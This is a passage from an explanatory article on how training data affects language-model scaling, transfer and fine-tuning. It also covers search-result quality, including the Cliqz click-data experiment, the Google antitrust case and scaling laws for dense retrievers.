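K and κ are fitted constants, and the two E terms are the irreducible losses. Changing the model's size, architecture or training settings barely moved this curve, but changing the pretraining data moved it substantially. Even removing duplicates from a dataset moved it slightly.

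Two of their models show how much the choice of training data can matter. Both had 417 million parameters and the same architecture. One was trained on about 8 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value, and the other on about the same number from C4. Both had an average loss of 3.58 across five collections of general text, but their losses on correct test answers were quite different.

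| Test | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 2.24 | 5.33 |
| Easier school science (ARC-Easy) | 5.73 | 6.25 |
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 5.26 | 5.63 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 3.02 | 2.95 |
| Practical physical problems (PIQA) | 3.96 | 3.76 |
| Average | 4.04 | 4.78 |

Training on the educational text led to higher scores on exams and science, while training on C4 led to slightly higher scores on everyday problems. MMLU accounts for most of the difference between the averages, and part of that gap may come from familiarity with the format of exam questions. Still, the models had the same size, number of training tokens and average loss on general text, so even those three figures together, let alone the token count by itself, do not determine what a model can do.

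In a more extreme case, Krajewski and colleagues found that models trained only on C4 improved predictably on eight general tests but did no better than chance on code and mathematics. Models trained on a mixture with 15% code and 10% mathematics improved on those subjects as well, so the number of tokens predicts ability only for a particular mixture of data.

Comparing losses is therefore a risky way to choose training data. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of questions asked in conversation. They measured loss on both web text and computer code, and the choice between these changed which collection seemed better at a given loss. In the 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend using their small experiments to compare models trained on the same data, but not to choose the data.

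Patel and colleagues are more optimistic about small experiments. They measure how well a model predicts each token in expert solutions to the target task, weighting some tokens more than others. Using models with 4 million to 90 million parameters, they predicted how 25 training collections would rank by the performance of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on each. The ranking was as accurate as one from testing small models directly, but needed about 10,000 times less compute. The method requires good solutions to the task, though a strong language model can write them.

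### Training and reasoning after pretraining

Most of these curves describe models straight after pretraining. Krajewski and colleagues warn that later training can change accuracy in ways their formula does not capture. For example, DeepSeek's large gain in mathematics from reinforcement learning required no further pretraining text.

Patel and colleagues tested how well loss ranks models that have been through these later stages. They compared 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The ranking by loss on general web text had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the ranking by accuracy, where 1 means perfect agreement. Their own measure, based on expert solutions, reached 0.81 on tests they had not used to develop it. Besides later training, differences in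 the families' pretraining data could also have contributed to the low correlation.

Longer reasoning can improve results without changing the model. Suppose a model with 90% accuracy per step checks its work and corrects 70% of its mistakes without adding new ones. Its accuracy per step rises to 97%, and its success on the 20-step task rises from 12% to 54%. With the exponent of 0.3 used earlier, the same improvement through training would take about 63 times as much data. But the model has to do the extra reasoning every time someone uses it, and checking helps only if the model can recognise its own errors.

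A model can also make several attempts at a task. If each has a 12% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have about a 92% chance of including a correct one. Zhao and Ren note that verification limits this gain, because a correct attempt is of little use if nobody can tell which one it is. Programming tests provide an automatic check. On one such test, Krajewski and colleagues found that −log Q, where Q is the chance that at least one attempt passes, fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. It fell faster for models with more training compute, so those models gained more from extra attempts.

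## How pretraining reduces the data a new task needs

Extra attempts and longer reasoning draw on what a model has already learned. To teach it a new task, a developer can fine-tune it on examples of that task. A pretrained model usually needs far fewer examples than one that starts from random parameters, and researchers can measure this reduction as an amount of data.

### Effective data transferred

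At OpenAI, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models only on Python code and others on English text first and Python afterwards. Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on 1 million characters of Python, and a model of the same size needs 100 million characters to reach that loss from scratch. Pretraining was then worth 99 million characters of Python. This amount is the effective data transferred, D_T, and it followed a simple formula:

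D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. The table uses these constants.

| Parameters | Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Effective data transferred | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
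| 40 million | 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 400 million | 300,000 | 342 million | 1,140 |
| 400 million | 3 million | 517 million | 172 |

The individual values are rough estimates. For the first row, Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 directly from their loss curves, twice what the formula gives.

Making the model ten times larger multiplies the transferred data by 2.4 (10^0.38), while using ten times as much Python multiplies it by only 1.5 (10^0.18). Matching the larger model's gain would take about 130 times as much Python, which Hernandez and colleagues round to 100. The comparison holds only when Python is scarce, which they define as at most a tenth of the amount that would bring a model of that size within about 1% of its best possible loss. With so little Python, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, but pretrained models kept improving.

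Pretraining on a mixture of half text and half code in other programming languages raised k to 210,000 and lowered α to 0.096, but left β unchanged. These constants imply that adding related code helps most when there is little Python to train on. The mixture transfers about 11 times as much data as text alone when the model has almost none, but only about four times as much for the 40-million-parameter model with 300,000 characters of Python.

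Some Python may have been hidden in the English text, so Hernandez and colleagues tested whether it explained the benefit by adding more, equal to 0.3% of the text. If hidden Python had explained the whole effect, the addition should have doubled the effective data, but the effective data increased 4.5 times. They concluded that most of the benefit came from the English. They measured only next-token prediction on Python, so the constants may not apply to other tasks.

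### Ossification

Pretraining can also make a model worse at learning a new task. The smallest pretrained models, with about 1 million parameters, did worse than models trained from scratch when both were trained on more than 100 million characters of Python. They did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size could use. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification because pretraining seemed to have left the parameters in a state that further training could not fully undo.

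"Scaling Laws for Transfer" reports ossification only in small models with abundant task data, where a developer has little need for pretraining anyway. The paper used training settings chosen for learning English from scratch and did not investigate whether better settings would remove the effect. Larger models might behave differently.

### Model size against task data

The exchange rate between model size and task data varies widely from one subject to another. At Apple, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on text from 12 sources, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. The loss on new text from each source followed a formula that Zhang and colleagues had proposed in 2024:

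L = E + A / (N^α × D^β)

Because the formula multiplies model size and task data, increasing either one reduces the absolute effect of increasing the other. The table shows how much of the error above the floor E would remain, calculated from the fitted exponents.

| Text for fine-tuning | With a 10× larger model | With 10× more task data |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 87% | 65% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 76% | 68% |
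| GitHub code | 72% | 76% |
| Legal texts | 65% | 89% |
| Wikipedia | 74% | 95% |

On GitHub code, making the model ten times larger helps about as much as having 15 times as much task data, far below the hundredfold figure for Python. On mathematics problems, it helps only about as much as doubling the task data. Bethune and colleagues point out that these problems look very different from the web text used in pretraining, while Wikipedia looks much like it, so a pretrained model has less left to learn from additional Wikipedia articles.

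The larger models had also trained on more text, at roughly 100 tokens per parameter, so the middle column combines the effects of size and pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects in experiments on bilingual models and found that using a larger model improved fine-tuning results more than adding pretraining data did. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) describes the mismatch between pretraining data and a task as a transfer gap. More pretraining is an inexpensive way to improve on the task when the gap is small, but collecting more task data is a better use of money when the gap is large.

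### Forgetting, and mixing old data back in

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that a model already had, which researchers call forgetting. Bethune and colleagues measured it as the rise in loss on general web text:

rise in loss = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

D is the amount of task data and p is the share of general pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data. More task data increases forgetting because the model trains for longer before it starts to overfit. Larger models forget less. Fine-tuning on 30 million tokens of mathematics problems raises the loss on general text by about 1.8 for the smallest model and 0.2 for the largest, according to the fitted constants.

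If general text makes up 1% of the mixture, the smallest model's loss rises by only about 0.12. Across the 12 sources, this 1% reduces the first term of the formula by a factor of 2 to 28. The constant E, about 0.05, remains, and Bethune and colleagues attribute it to fine-tuning with a higher learning rate than the one at the end of pretraining.

In one run, the remedy took only about 600,000 tokens of general text and barely changed the loss on the task. It sometimes improved results on the task by reducing overfitting, and *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar benefit. A very small set of general text gave less protection in long runs, because the model began to overfit to that text as well.

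### Putting task data into pretraining

A developer who controls pretraining can include the task data from the start. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), Baek, Maini and colleagues tested this at DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, drawing up to 5% of the mixture from a specialised collection of 300 million tokens, and then fine-tuned them on the same collection. They trained the comparison models on the specialised text only during fine-tuning.

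| Specialised text | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75× | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56× | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40× | 23% |

On proofs, the smaller model overtook one three times its size. However, the larger model had trained on only 200 billion general tokens, and a company can often download an open model that has trained on trillions. The experiment shows that early exposure helps, but not that pretraining a small model is better than fine-tuning the best available one. Baek and colleagues estimate that the savings from running the smaller model would cover the cost of pretraining it after about 1 trillion tokens of use.

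When specialised text made up 5% of the pretraining mixture, the model passed through it about 33 times, yet it overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model that had not trained on that text before. As in Sedova and colleagues' experiments, the surrounding general text seems to have limited memorisation. Mixing 10% general text into fine-tuning improved the comparison models, but they still fell well short of those that had seen the specialised text during pretraining.

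Early exposure can do harm when the collection is very small. If a collection of 3 million tokens makes up only 0.1% of 200 billion training tokens, the model passes through it about 67 times. With 30 million tokens, adding the collection only for the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than including it throughout. With 3 million tokens, even adding it this late caused too much overfitting. The best share also depends on the length of training. For the music collection, it was 10% in runs below about 30 billion tokens but 2% in the longest runs.

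### Harm from longer pretraining

These results don't show how long pretraining should last. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case in which more pretraining made a model worse after fine-tuning. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse than that version at following instructions and about 2% worse on a set of science questions, roughly level with a version trained on 1.5 trillion.

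A similar model with 7 billion parameters showed no such harm at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,300 or more for the small model, so the larger model may not have been trained long enough for the harm to appear. The harm also depended on the type of fine-tuning. When Springer and colleagues taught the small model to interpret images, longer pretraining lowered some of its text scores but not its image scores.

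Their explanation is that long pretraining makes a model's abilities more fragile. They trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Eventually the extra damage outweighed the gain from the additional data, and the same happened with fine-tuning on several tasks. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduced the damage but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

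An approximation in Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, makes the mechanism more precise:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × d² × κ

Here d is the distance that fine-tuning moves the parameters, and κ is how sharply the pretraining loss curves upward in that direction. Doubling the distance quadruples the damage, as does quadrupling the curvature. The approximation applies only to small changes in the parameters. This problem is almost the opposite of ossification, because small changes to the parameters have too large an effect.

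Replies to Springer and colleagues mostly blame the drop in learning rate at the end of pretraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined a model with 3 billion parameters that was trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Its sensitivity to noise and its forgetting after fine-tuning both rose suddenly when the rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation. The number of tokens may still matter, because Springer and colleagues' small models all ended with a learning rate of zero, yet those pretrained for longer were more fragile. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

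If lowering the learning rate causes the harm, keeping it constant should help. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models had a higher loss after pretraining, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above the best models trained with a falling rate. The advantage was 0.7 points for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. These gains are small, and the main comparisons hold the amount of pretraining fixed, so they don't establish that a constant rate would prevent the harm however long pretraining continues.

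Watts and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the original finding, tested a training method that favours flatter regions of the loss. At each step, it first moves the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the slope at that point to calculate the update. For a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the general loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5. The method roughly doubles the computation per step, but a developer can limit its use to the end of pretraining. Using it for 50 billion tokens on a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion reduced forgetting after mathematics training by 31%.

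*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger weight decay during pretraining also led to larger gains from fine-tuning. The harm to fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as the number of tokens. Researchers have demonstrated this harm mainly in small models trained on thousands of tokens per parameter.

### Learning from examples in the input

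In-context learning is the limiting case of transfer, where a few examples in the input replace the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues extended their formula to this case. They estimated that for a text-trained model the size of GPT-3, pretraining is worth about 370 million characters of Python, even when the model has almost no Python to learn from. Another 300 characters of examples would multiply that by 2.8, to about 1 billion. They compared this with GPT-3's scores on a set of language tests, which were 10 to 15 points higher with a few examples than with none.

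The estimate is speculative because it extrapolates to models about 100 times larger than those in the experiments and to about 100,000 times less data. It also assumes that a model learns as much from text in its input as from fine-tuning on the same text.

Experiments with artificial data suggest why pretraining produces this ability. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters with labels. The models learned to use the labels in their input when the data contained many rare characters that each tended to appear several times in a short stretch. When the data contained a few common characters spread evenly, the models memorised the labels instead. Ordinary text also has many rare words that appear in clusters. An unusual name, for example, may appear ten times in one article and then not at all in the next thousand.

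The variety of training tasks also matters. Allan Raventós and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers trained on a small number of artificial regression problems could handle only problems like those they had seen. Models trained on more than a certain number of problems could solve new ones from examples in the input.

Evidence from real text suggests that in-context learning depends on repeated patterns in the training data. In 2024 Yanda Chen and colleagues looked for pairs of phrases with a similar structure in the same passage, such as two sentences that each name a country and its capital. When they removed these pairs from the training data, accuracy on in-context tasks fell by 51%, compared with 2% when they removed text at random. A dataset can therefore become much less useful for in-context learning even if its token count barely changes.

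## Search: how result quality depends on training data

A search engine can learn from its users by counting which results they click after each query and ranking those results higher the next time. It can also learn by training a dense retriever, a model that matches queries with documents by meaning, on pairs of queries and documents that answer them. More clicks help mainly with unusual queries, while more training pairs have steadily improved dense retrievers over the range researchers have tested.

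### An experiment with click data

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Google's results are good because of its algorithms or its data, because search companies keep their logs private. Common queries may also be easier to answer than rare ones, so better results on common queries might have little to do with the number of past clicks.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* by working with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. Cliqz ran the same queries many times through the same algorithm and index of web pages, changing only how much click data the algorithm could use.

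The queries came from one week in April 2020. Cliqz software in its own browser and in a Firefox extension anonymously recorded what people searched for on any search engine. Cliqz sorted the German users' queries into five groups by frequency and drew 1,000 at random from each.

| Group | Share of traffic | Share of distinct queries | Average searches per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most popular) | 11% | 0.2% | 72.1 |
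| 2 | 6% | 0.8% | 9.8 |
| 3 | 10% | 4% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 18% | 20% | 1.2 |
| 5 (rarest) | 56% | 75% | 1.0 |

Groups 4 and 5 together made up 74% of the traffic.

For each query, the log records how often people clicked each page. Cliqz multiplied these counts by each of 12 fractions, from 100% down to 0.1%, and rounded the results down. With half the data, a page with ten clicks keeps five, but with 1% it keeps none, so the algorithm has no record that anyone clicked it.

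The algorithm also uses clicks from similar queries, so a search for "Lady Gaga best hits" can use clicks from "Lady Gaga best songs". *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates the effect with a new query that resembles three old ones. Across the old queries, four pages have 5, 6, 2 and 2 clicks in total. Halving and rounding each page's count for each query leaves the first two pages with two clicks each and the other two with none, so the last two drop out of the results. The first two also swap places.

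Two research assistants and 563 paid online workers then rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them. They saw the top five results from Google, from Bing and from Cliqz at five levels of data, and on average four people rated each set.

For the three more popular groups of queries, the ratings rose until Cliqz had about 20% of its data and then levelled off. For the two rarer groups, the ratings were much lower and still rising when Cliqz had all its data. Klein and colleagues also measured how many of Cliqz's top five results matched Google's and found the same pattern. Even for the most popular queries, the overlap stopped rising at about 65%, although the raters liked both engines' results equally. A query can have several good answers, so overlap with Google is only a rough measure of quality.

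Klein and colleagues argue that their method understates the value of data, because a real search engine with fewer users would have noisier counts and less data for tuning its algorithm. But rounding down overstates it for rare queries. A page with a single click loses it at the first cut, from 100% to 90%, whereas deleting a random tenth of all clicks would usually leave that click in place. The continued rise for rare queries may therefore be partly due to the rounding.

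The comparison between search engines supports the main finding. Cliqz, Bing and Google did about equally well on popular queries. On rare queries, Google's ratings fell only slightly, while Cliqz's fell a lot. But Google also has a different algorithm and index, which could matter more for rare queries than for popular ones. Cliqz had only its own data, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap Google's data would close.

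### Clicks on larger search engines

Klein et al. compare their results with three studies that used clicks to measure quality. He et al. (2017) examined several hundred billion searches on two large search engines. Users clicked the top result more often for queries that had been searched more often before, though each additional search added less. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) also found that more data improved results on Yahoo, and that quality improved faster when the search engine could follow individual users over time. These two studies used existing traffic, so neither could fully separate the effect of the amount of data from that of query difficulty.

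Lei, Chen and Sen ran a randomised trial with a smaller Chinese search engine that normally received data from the market leader. Cutting off this data for some users reduced clicks on the engine's search suggestions by 4.6%. The engine could adjust its algorithm to the loss, as a real company would, while Cliqz's algorithm stayed fixed. The trial is therefore a better guide to the practical effect of losing data, but it measured clicks on suggestions rather than the quality of results.

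He et al. found that popular queries account for most searches, whereas at Cliqz rare queries made up 74%. Much of the difference probably comes from sample size. Cliqz counted one week of searches by a fairly small group of people, and a query that appears once in such a sample might appear thousands of times on Google. The 74% is best read as the share of a small search engine's traffic that comes from queries it sees too rarely to learn much from. The share would be lower for a large search engine.

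### The Google antitrust case

In August 2024, a federal court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising. The court reasoned in part that Google's agreements to be the default search engine on phones and browsers gave it user data that rivals could not get. It found that Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Bing does in over 17 years. The difference was clearest for rare queries. Of 3.7 million distinct query phrases compared, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

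A 16-fold advantage in data need not produce a large advantage in quality, and Google and the US Department of Justice disagreed at trial about how quickly the returns diminish. Google's expert, Professor Fox, used an experiment to argue that user data explained little of the gap in quality between Google and Bing. One objection in the trial slides from the US Department of Justice (2023) is that Google tunes its search engine to the same kind of human ratings that the experiment used to measure quality, which the Department called "teaching to the test". The experiment would then overstate Google's lead over Bing, and the same benefit from data would account for a larger share of the real lead. For example, if data were worth 1 point of a measured 10-point lead, but the real lead were 5 points, data's share would be 20% rather than 10%.

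The slides also argue that the experiment could not measure some important benefits of user data. They quote a 2017 document that says ordinary web results fill only a small part of the page for many queries. Much of the rest is special features, such as maps or direct answers, which can also depend on user data.

Neither side had tested how more data would affect Bing itself. According to a trial transcript from the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2023), a lawyer asked one expert witness whether doubling Bing's user data would improve its results substantially. The witness suspected it would but could not say without an experiment. The Cliqz results suggest that both sides could be partly right, since more data had almost stopped improving results for popular queries but still helped with rare ones.

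In its September 2025 remedies decision, the court found that Google uses data about its users at every step of search, according to passages quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. The data helps Google decide which sites to visit and how often, what to put in its index, how to keep results up to date and how to rank them. The Cliqz experiment kept the index fixed, so it did not measure any benefit from clicks before the ranking step.

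The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) ordered Google to share some of its search index and user-interaction data, but not its advertising data, with qualified competitors. This was a narrower set of data than the government had wanted. The court also ordered Google to offer competitors syndicated search results and search text ads, but declined to ban Google's payments for default placement. It entered its final judgment that December (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

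Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the ruling during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). In May the judge refused for the time being, because data-sharing was still months away and its potential harm was still unclear. The government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can renew its request, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports that the licence terms, privacy safeguards and list of qualified competitors were still unsettled. Google has since complained that the enforcers' proposals go beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

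The appeal is still open. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, defends the data-sharing order and argues that the court used the wrong legal test when it rejected a ban on payments. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

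The European Union's Digital Markets Act already gives rival search engines the right to request such data from Google. Klein and colleagues consider data-sharing necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient. Better results would not automatically bring a small search engine more users, and it would still have to pay for its own index and algorithm.

### Training a model to match queries with documents

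Click counts help only when a new query resembles earlier ones. A dense retriever can match the query "cheap flights" to a page about "low-cost airfares" even if nobody has searched for either phrase before.

Training usually starts from a pretrained language model, such as Google's BERT. The model turns the query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for each document or passage. To score a match, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The developer supplies a query, one passage that answers it, and a set of other passages, called negatives, which are often picked at random. The loss depends on how the score of the right passage, s⁺, compares with the scores of the negatives, s⁻:

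loss = −log( e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + sum of e^(s⁻)) )

Suppose the right passage scores 5 and two negatives score 3 and 1. Raising e to these powers gives about 148, 20 and 3, so the right passage gets 87% of the total and the loss is 0.14. If the right passage swapped scores with the first negative, its share would be only 12% and the loss would be 2.14. Contrastive training changes the parameters so that the query's embedding scores higher with the right passage and lower with the negatives. The loss has the same form as in next-token prediction, with passages in place of tokens.

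Negatives, passages that don't answer the query, are easy to find because a passage picked at random is very unlikely to answer it. Correct pairs of a query and a passage are scarcer, because they come from people who label passages or from logs of what users clicked. In a scaling law for dense retrieval, the amount of data is therefore the number of distinct correct pairs.

### The first scaling law for dense retrieval

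In *Scaling Laws For Dense Retrieval*, Fang, Mao and colleagues (2024) trained retrievers on two public collections. MS MARCO has about 500,000 English training queries and 8.8 million passages, and T2Ranking has more than 300,000 Chinese queries and over 2 million passages. For each test query, they calculated a loss from how the retriever scored the right passage against 256 randomly chosen other passages. They used this loss because ordinary ranking scores change only when passages swap places and can therefore miss small improvements.

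With model size fixed, the loss followed a power law with a floor:

L(D) = (B / D)^β + δ

D is the number of labelled pairs and δ is the irreducible loss. The last row of the table follows from the exponents.

| | MS MARCO | T2Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent, β | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| Irreducible loss, δ | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Error above the floor left after 10× data | 9% | 32% |

Both exponents are higher than the 0.28 to 0.37 estimated for language models, so error above the floor falls faster with each tenfold increase in data. The fit is looser for MS MARCO. Fang and colleagues expect a floor because the labels are incomplete. A passage that answers a query may be unlabeled because nobody checked it, and people sometimes disagree about whether a passage is relevant.

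The source of the labels also affects how much additional data helps. Fang and colleagues compared human labels with three automatic methods, all tested on human-labelled queries. The crudest method takes a sentence from a passage and treats it as a query for that passage. With this method, loss fell most slowly as the number of pairs grew, probably because real users rarely search by copying a sentence from the answer. Queries generated by docT5query, a model trained on human examples, and by ChatGLM3, a general language model, were more useful. The paper is inconsistent about which source was best. The text ranks human labels first, but a figure caption says that ChatGLM3 overtook them at 500,000 pairs.

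Ranking scores improved as the loss fell, and they improved sharply once it dropped below about 0.25. Fang and colleagues call this an emergent ability, though some of the jump may arise because the scores count only the top ten results. A relevant passage that moves from 15th place to 11th doesn't change such a score, but a move from 11th to 10th raises it.

### Repeating the same pairs

Fang and colleagues trained every model for 10,000 steps. In practice, developers have few labelled pairs and go through them many times, until the model starts to overfit. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, measured the lowest loss that a model reaches before this happens. They trained five sizes of BERT on seven subsets of MS MARCO, ranging from 5,000 to 320,000 pairs, and fitted one formula to all 35 results:

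loss = 100.28 × N^−0.16 × U^−0.21

Doubling the number of unique pairs (U) cuts the loss by about 13%, and doubling the number of parameters, excluding embeddings (N), cuts it by about 11%. With 64 times as many unique pairs, the loss should fall to about 42% of its starting value (64^−0.206 ≈ 0.42).

The table compares the formula's predictions with the results for BERT-Medium, which has 26 million parameters by this count. The predictions use the unrounded exponents, 0.161 and 0.206. The last column converts each measured loss into the geometric average, over the test queries, of the probability for the right passage.

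| Unique pairs | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.11 | 1.108 | 33% |
| 20,000 | 0.83 | 0.844 | 43% |
| 80,000 | 0.63 | 0.630 | 53% |
| 320,000 | 0.47 | 0.463 | 63% |

The measured loss with the largest dataset was 41.8% of the loss with the smallest. Each figure is an average over five learning rates, which had little effect on the lowest loss but changed how quickly the model reached it.

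Fu and Zhan included BERT-Medium when they fitted the formula, which partly explains the close match. In a harder test, they fitted the formula only to the three smallest models, trained on up to 80,000 pairs, and used it to predict the results of the two largest models at 160,000 and 320,000 pairs. The average error was 4.5%.

BERT-Medium reached its lowest loss on 40,000 pairs after 4,000 steps of 1,024 pairs, or about 100 passes through the data. Language models in pretraining often overfit after far fewer passes. Random negatives may explain part of the difference, because a query can appear with different wrong passages on each pass. The learning rates in these experiments were also low, so each pass changed the model only slightly.

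As in pretraining on scarce text, weight decay helped. The best strength was inversely proportional to the number of pairs, so halving the data meant doubling the weight decay. With weight decay, a small BERT model ranked results better on MS MARCO and on three collections of questions that it had not trained on.

The formula multiplies the effects of model size and data, as the formula for fine-tuning on specialised text does. A version that adds separate terms, like the Chinchilla formula, had a typical error of 0.076, compared with 0.035 for the multiplied form. In the multiplied form, extra data improves a larger model by the same percentage as a smaller one.

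Fu and Zhan's best fit has no irreducible loss, and they suggest that enough data and a large enough model might bring the loss close to zero. This is hard to reconcile with the missing labels and disagreements that Fang and colleagues describe. More likely, there is an irreducible loss, but it is too far below the measured losses to show up in the fit. The lowest loss among the 35 models was 0.375.

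The two papers' exponents are not directly comparable. For BERT-Base, the largest model in both studies, Fang and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 0.06 with 320,000 pairs, while Fu and Zhan's gives about 0.39. This gap suggests that differences in training or testing affected the results as much as the amount of data did. Leaving the floor out of a formula also lowers its exponent, as it did in the early scaling laws for language models.

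In Fu and Zhan's experiments, sorting the 35 models by loss put them in almost exactly the same order as sorting them by any of four measures of ranking quality. However, the test used a pool of 100,000 passages, while a web search engine has to find the right page among billions, including many that are nearly right. Random negatives give a model little practice at telling the right page from the nearly right ones. Developers often add hard negatives, which are wrong passages that look relevant, but neither scaling law covers that kind of training.

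### Buying labels or using a larger model

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on more labelled pairs or on a larger model. Fu and Zhan calculate that, counting only fine-tuning compute, enlarging the model is about 1.46 times as efficient as adding data. They checked this with two runs that used nearly the same compute, 8% more for the larger model. BERT-Base, with 86 million parameters and about 20,000 pairs, reached a loss of 0.690, while BERT-Medium, with less than a third as many parameters and about 40,000 pairs, reached 0.720.

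That calculation leaves out the costs of labelling data and running the model. Including the cost of labels strengthens the case for a larger model, but including the cost of running it makes the case much weaker. Fang and colleagues estimated the costs of labelling, training and running a model, assuming $0.60 for each labelled pair. With $20,000 for labels and training, the best model size under their formula is 13 billion parameters. Training it would cost about $400, which leaves enough for roughly 33,000 pairs.

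A search engine also has to run the model once on every page in its index. Under Fang and colleagues' assumptions, processing 30 trillion pages would cost about $0.43 per parameter, or $5.6 billion for the 13-billion-parameter model. When they included this cost, the best size fell to a few million parameters. A company searching a million internal documents would pay less than $200 to process them with the larger model, so the best model size depends heavily on the size of the collection. The 13-billion figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest English model in the experiments had fewer than 100 million parameters.

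### Pretraining, embedding size and generative retrieval

A retriever also benefits from its language model's pretraining, which comes before any training on labelled pairs. In 2025 Jacob Portes and colleagues at Databricks compared models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters, pretrained on between 1 billion and more than 2 trillion tokens. Retrieval on unfamiliar collections improved predictably with model size, pretraining length and total pretraining compute. Models that were better at in-context learning were also better at retrieval. A developer who cannot afford more labels can therefore improve retrieval by starting with a better pretrained model.

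More data of either kind cannot remove a limit set by the length of the embeddings. If each embedding were a single number, multiplying it by a query's number could only rank the documents from highest to lowest or the reverse, so only two different pairs of documents could ever be the top two results. With two numbers per embedding, at most about 2,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs from 1,000 documents could be the top two. Longer embeddings allow many more combinations, but the number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the size of the collection.

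Orion Weller and colleagues measured this limit in 2025. They dropped the language model and adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the test answers, which gives the best result that any training could achieve. They extrapolated from small collections and estimated that embeddings of 1,024 numbers can represent every possible pair of results for up to about 4 million documents. Real queries do not require every possible pair, so the limit matters less for ordinary searches than for queries that combine unrelated conditions.

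One test used simple questions about which people like a certain thing. The leading dense retrievers found fewer than 20% of the right documents in their top 100 results, while an old word-matching method found most of them. Training a retriever on similar examples barely helped, which suggests that unfamiliar text was not the cause. Systems can avoid the problem by storing several embeddings per document or by combining dense retrieval with word matching.

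In generative retrieval, a model learns the collection during training and answers a query by producing a document's identifier, without using document embeddings. Ronak Pradeep and colleagues tested this approach in 2023 on collections of up to 8.8 million passages. Synthetic training data, in the form of model-written queries for each passage, mattered most. Without it, the model learns to connect passages with identifiers but gets little practice in connecting queries with identifiers. Larger models did not reliably help, and on the full collection a model with 11 billion parameters did worse than one with 3 billion. Adding a document requires more training, whereas a dense retriever only has to compute one new embedding.

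### Models that search in several steps

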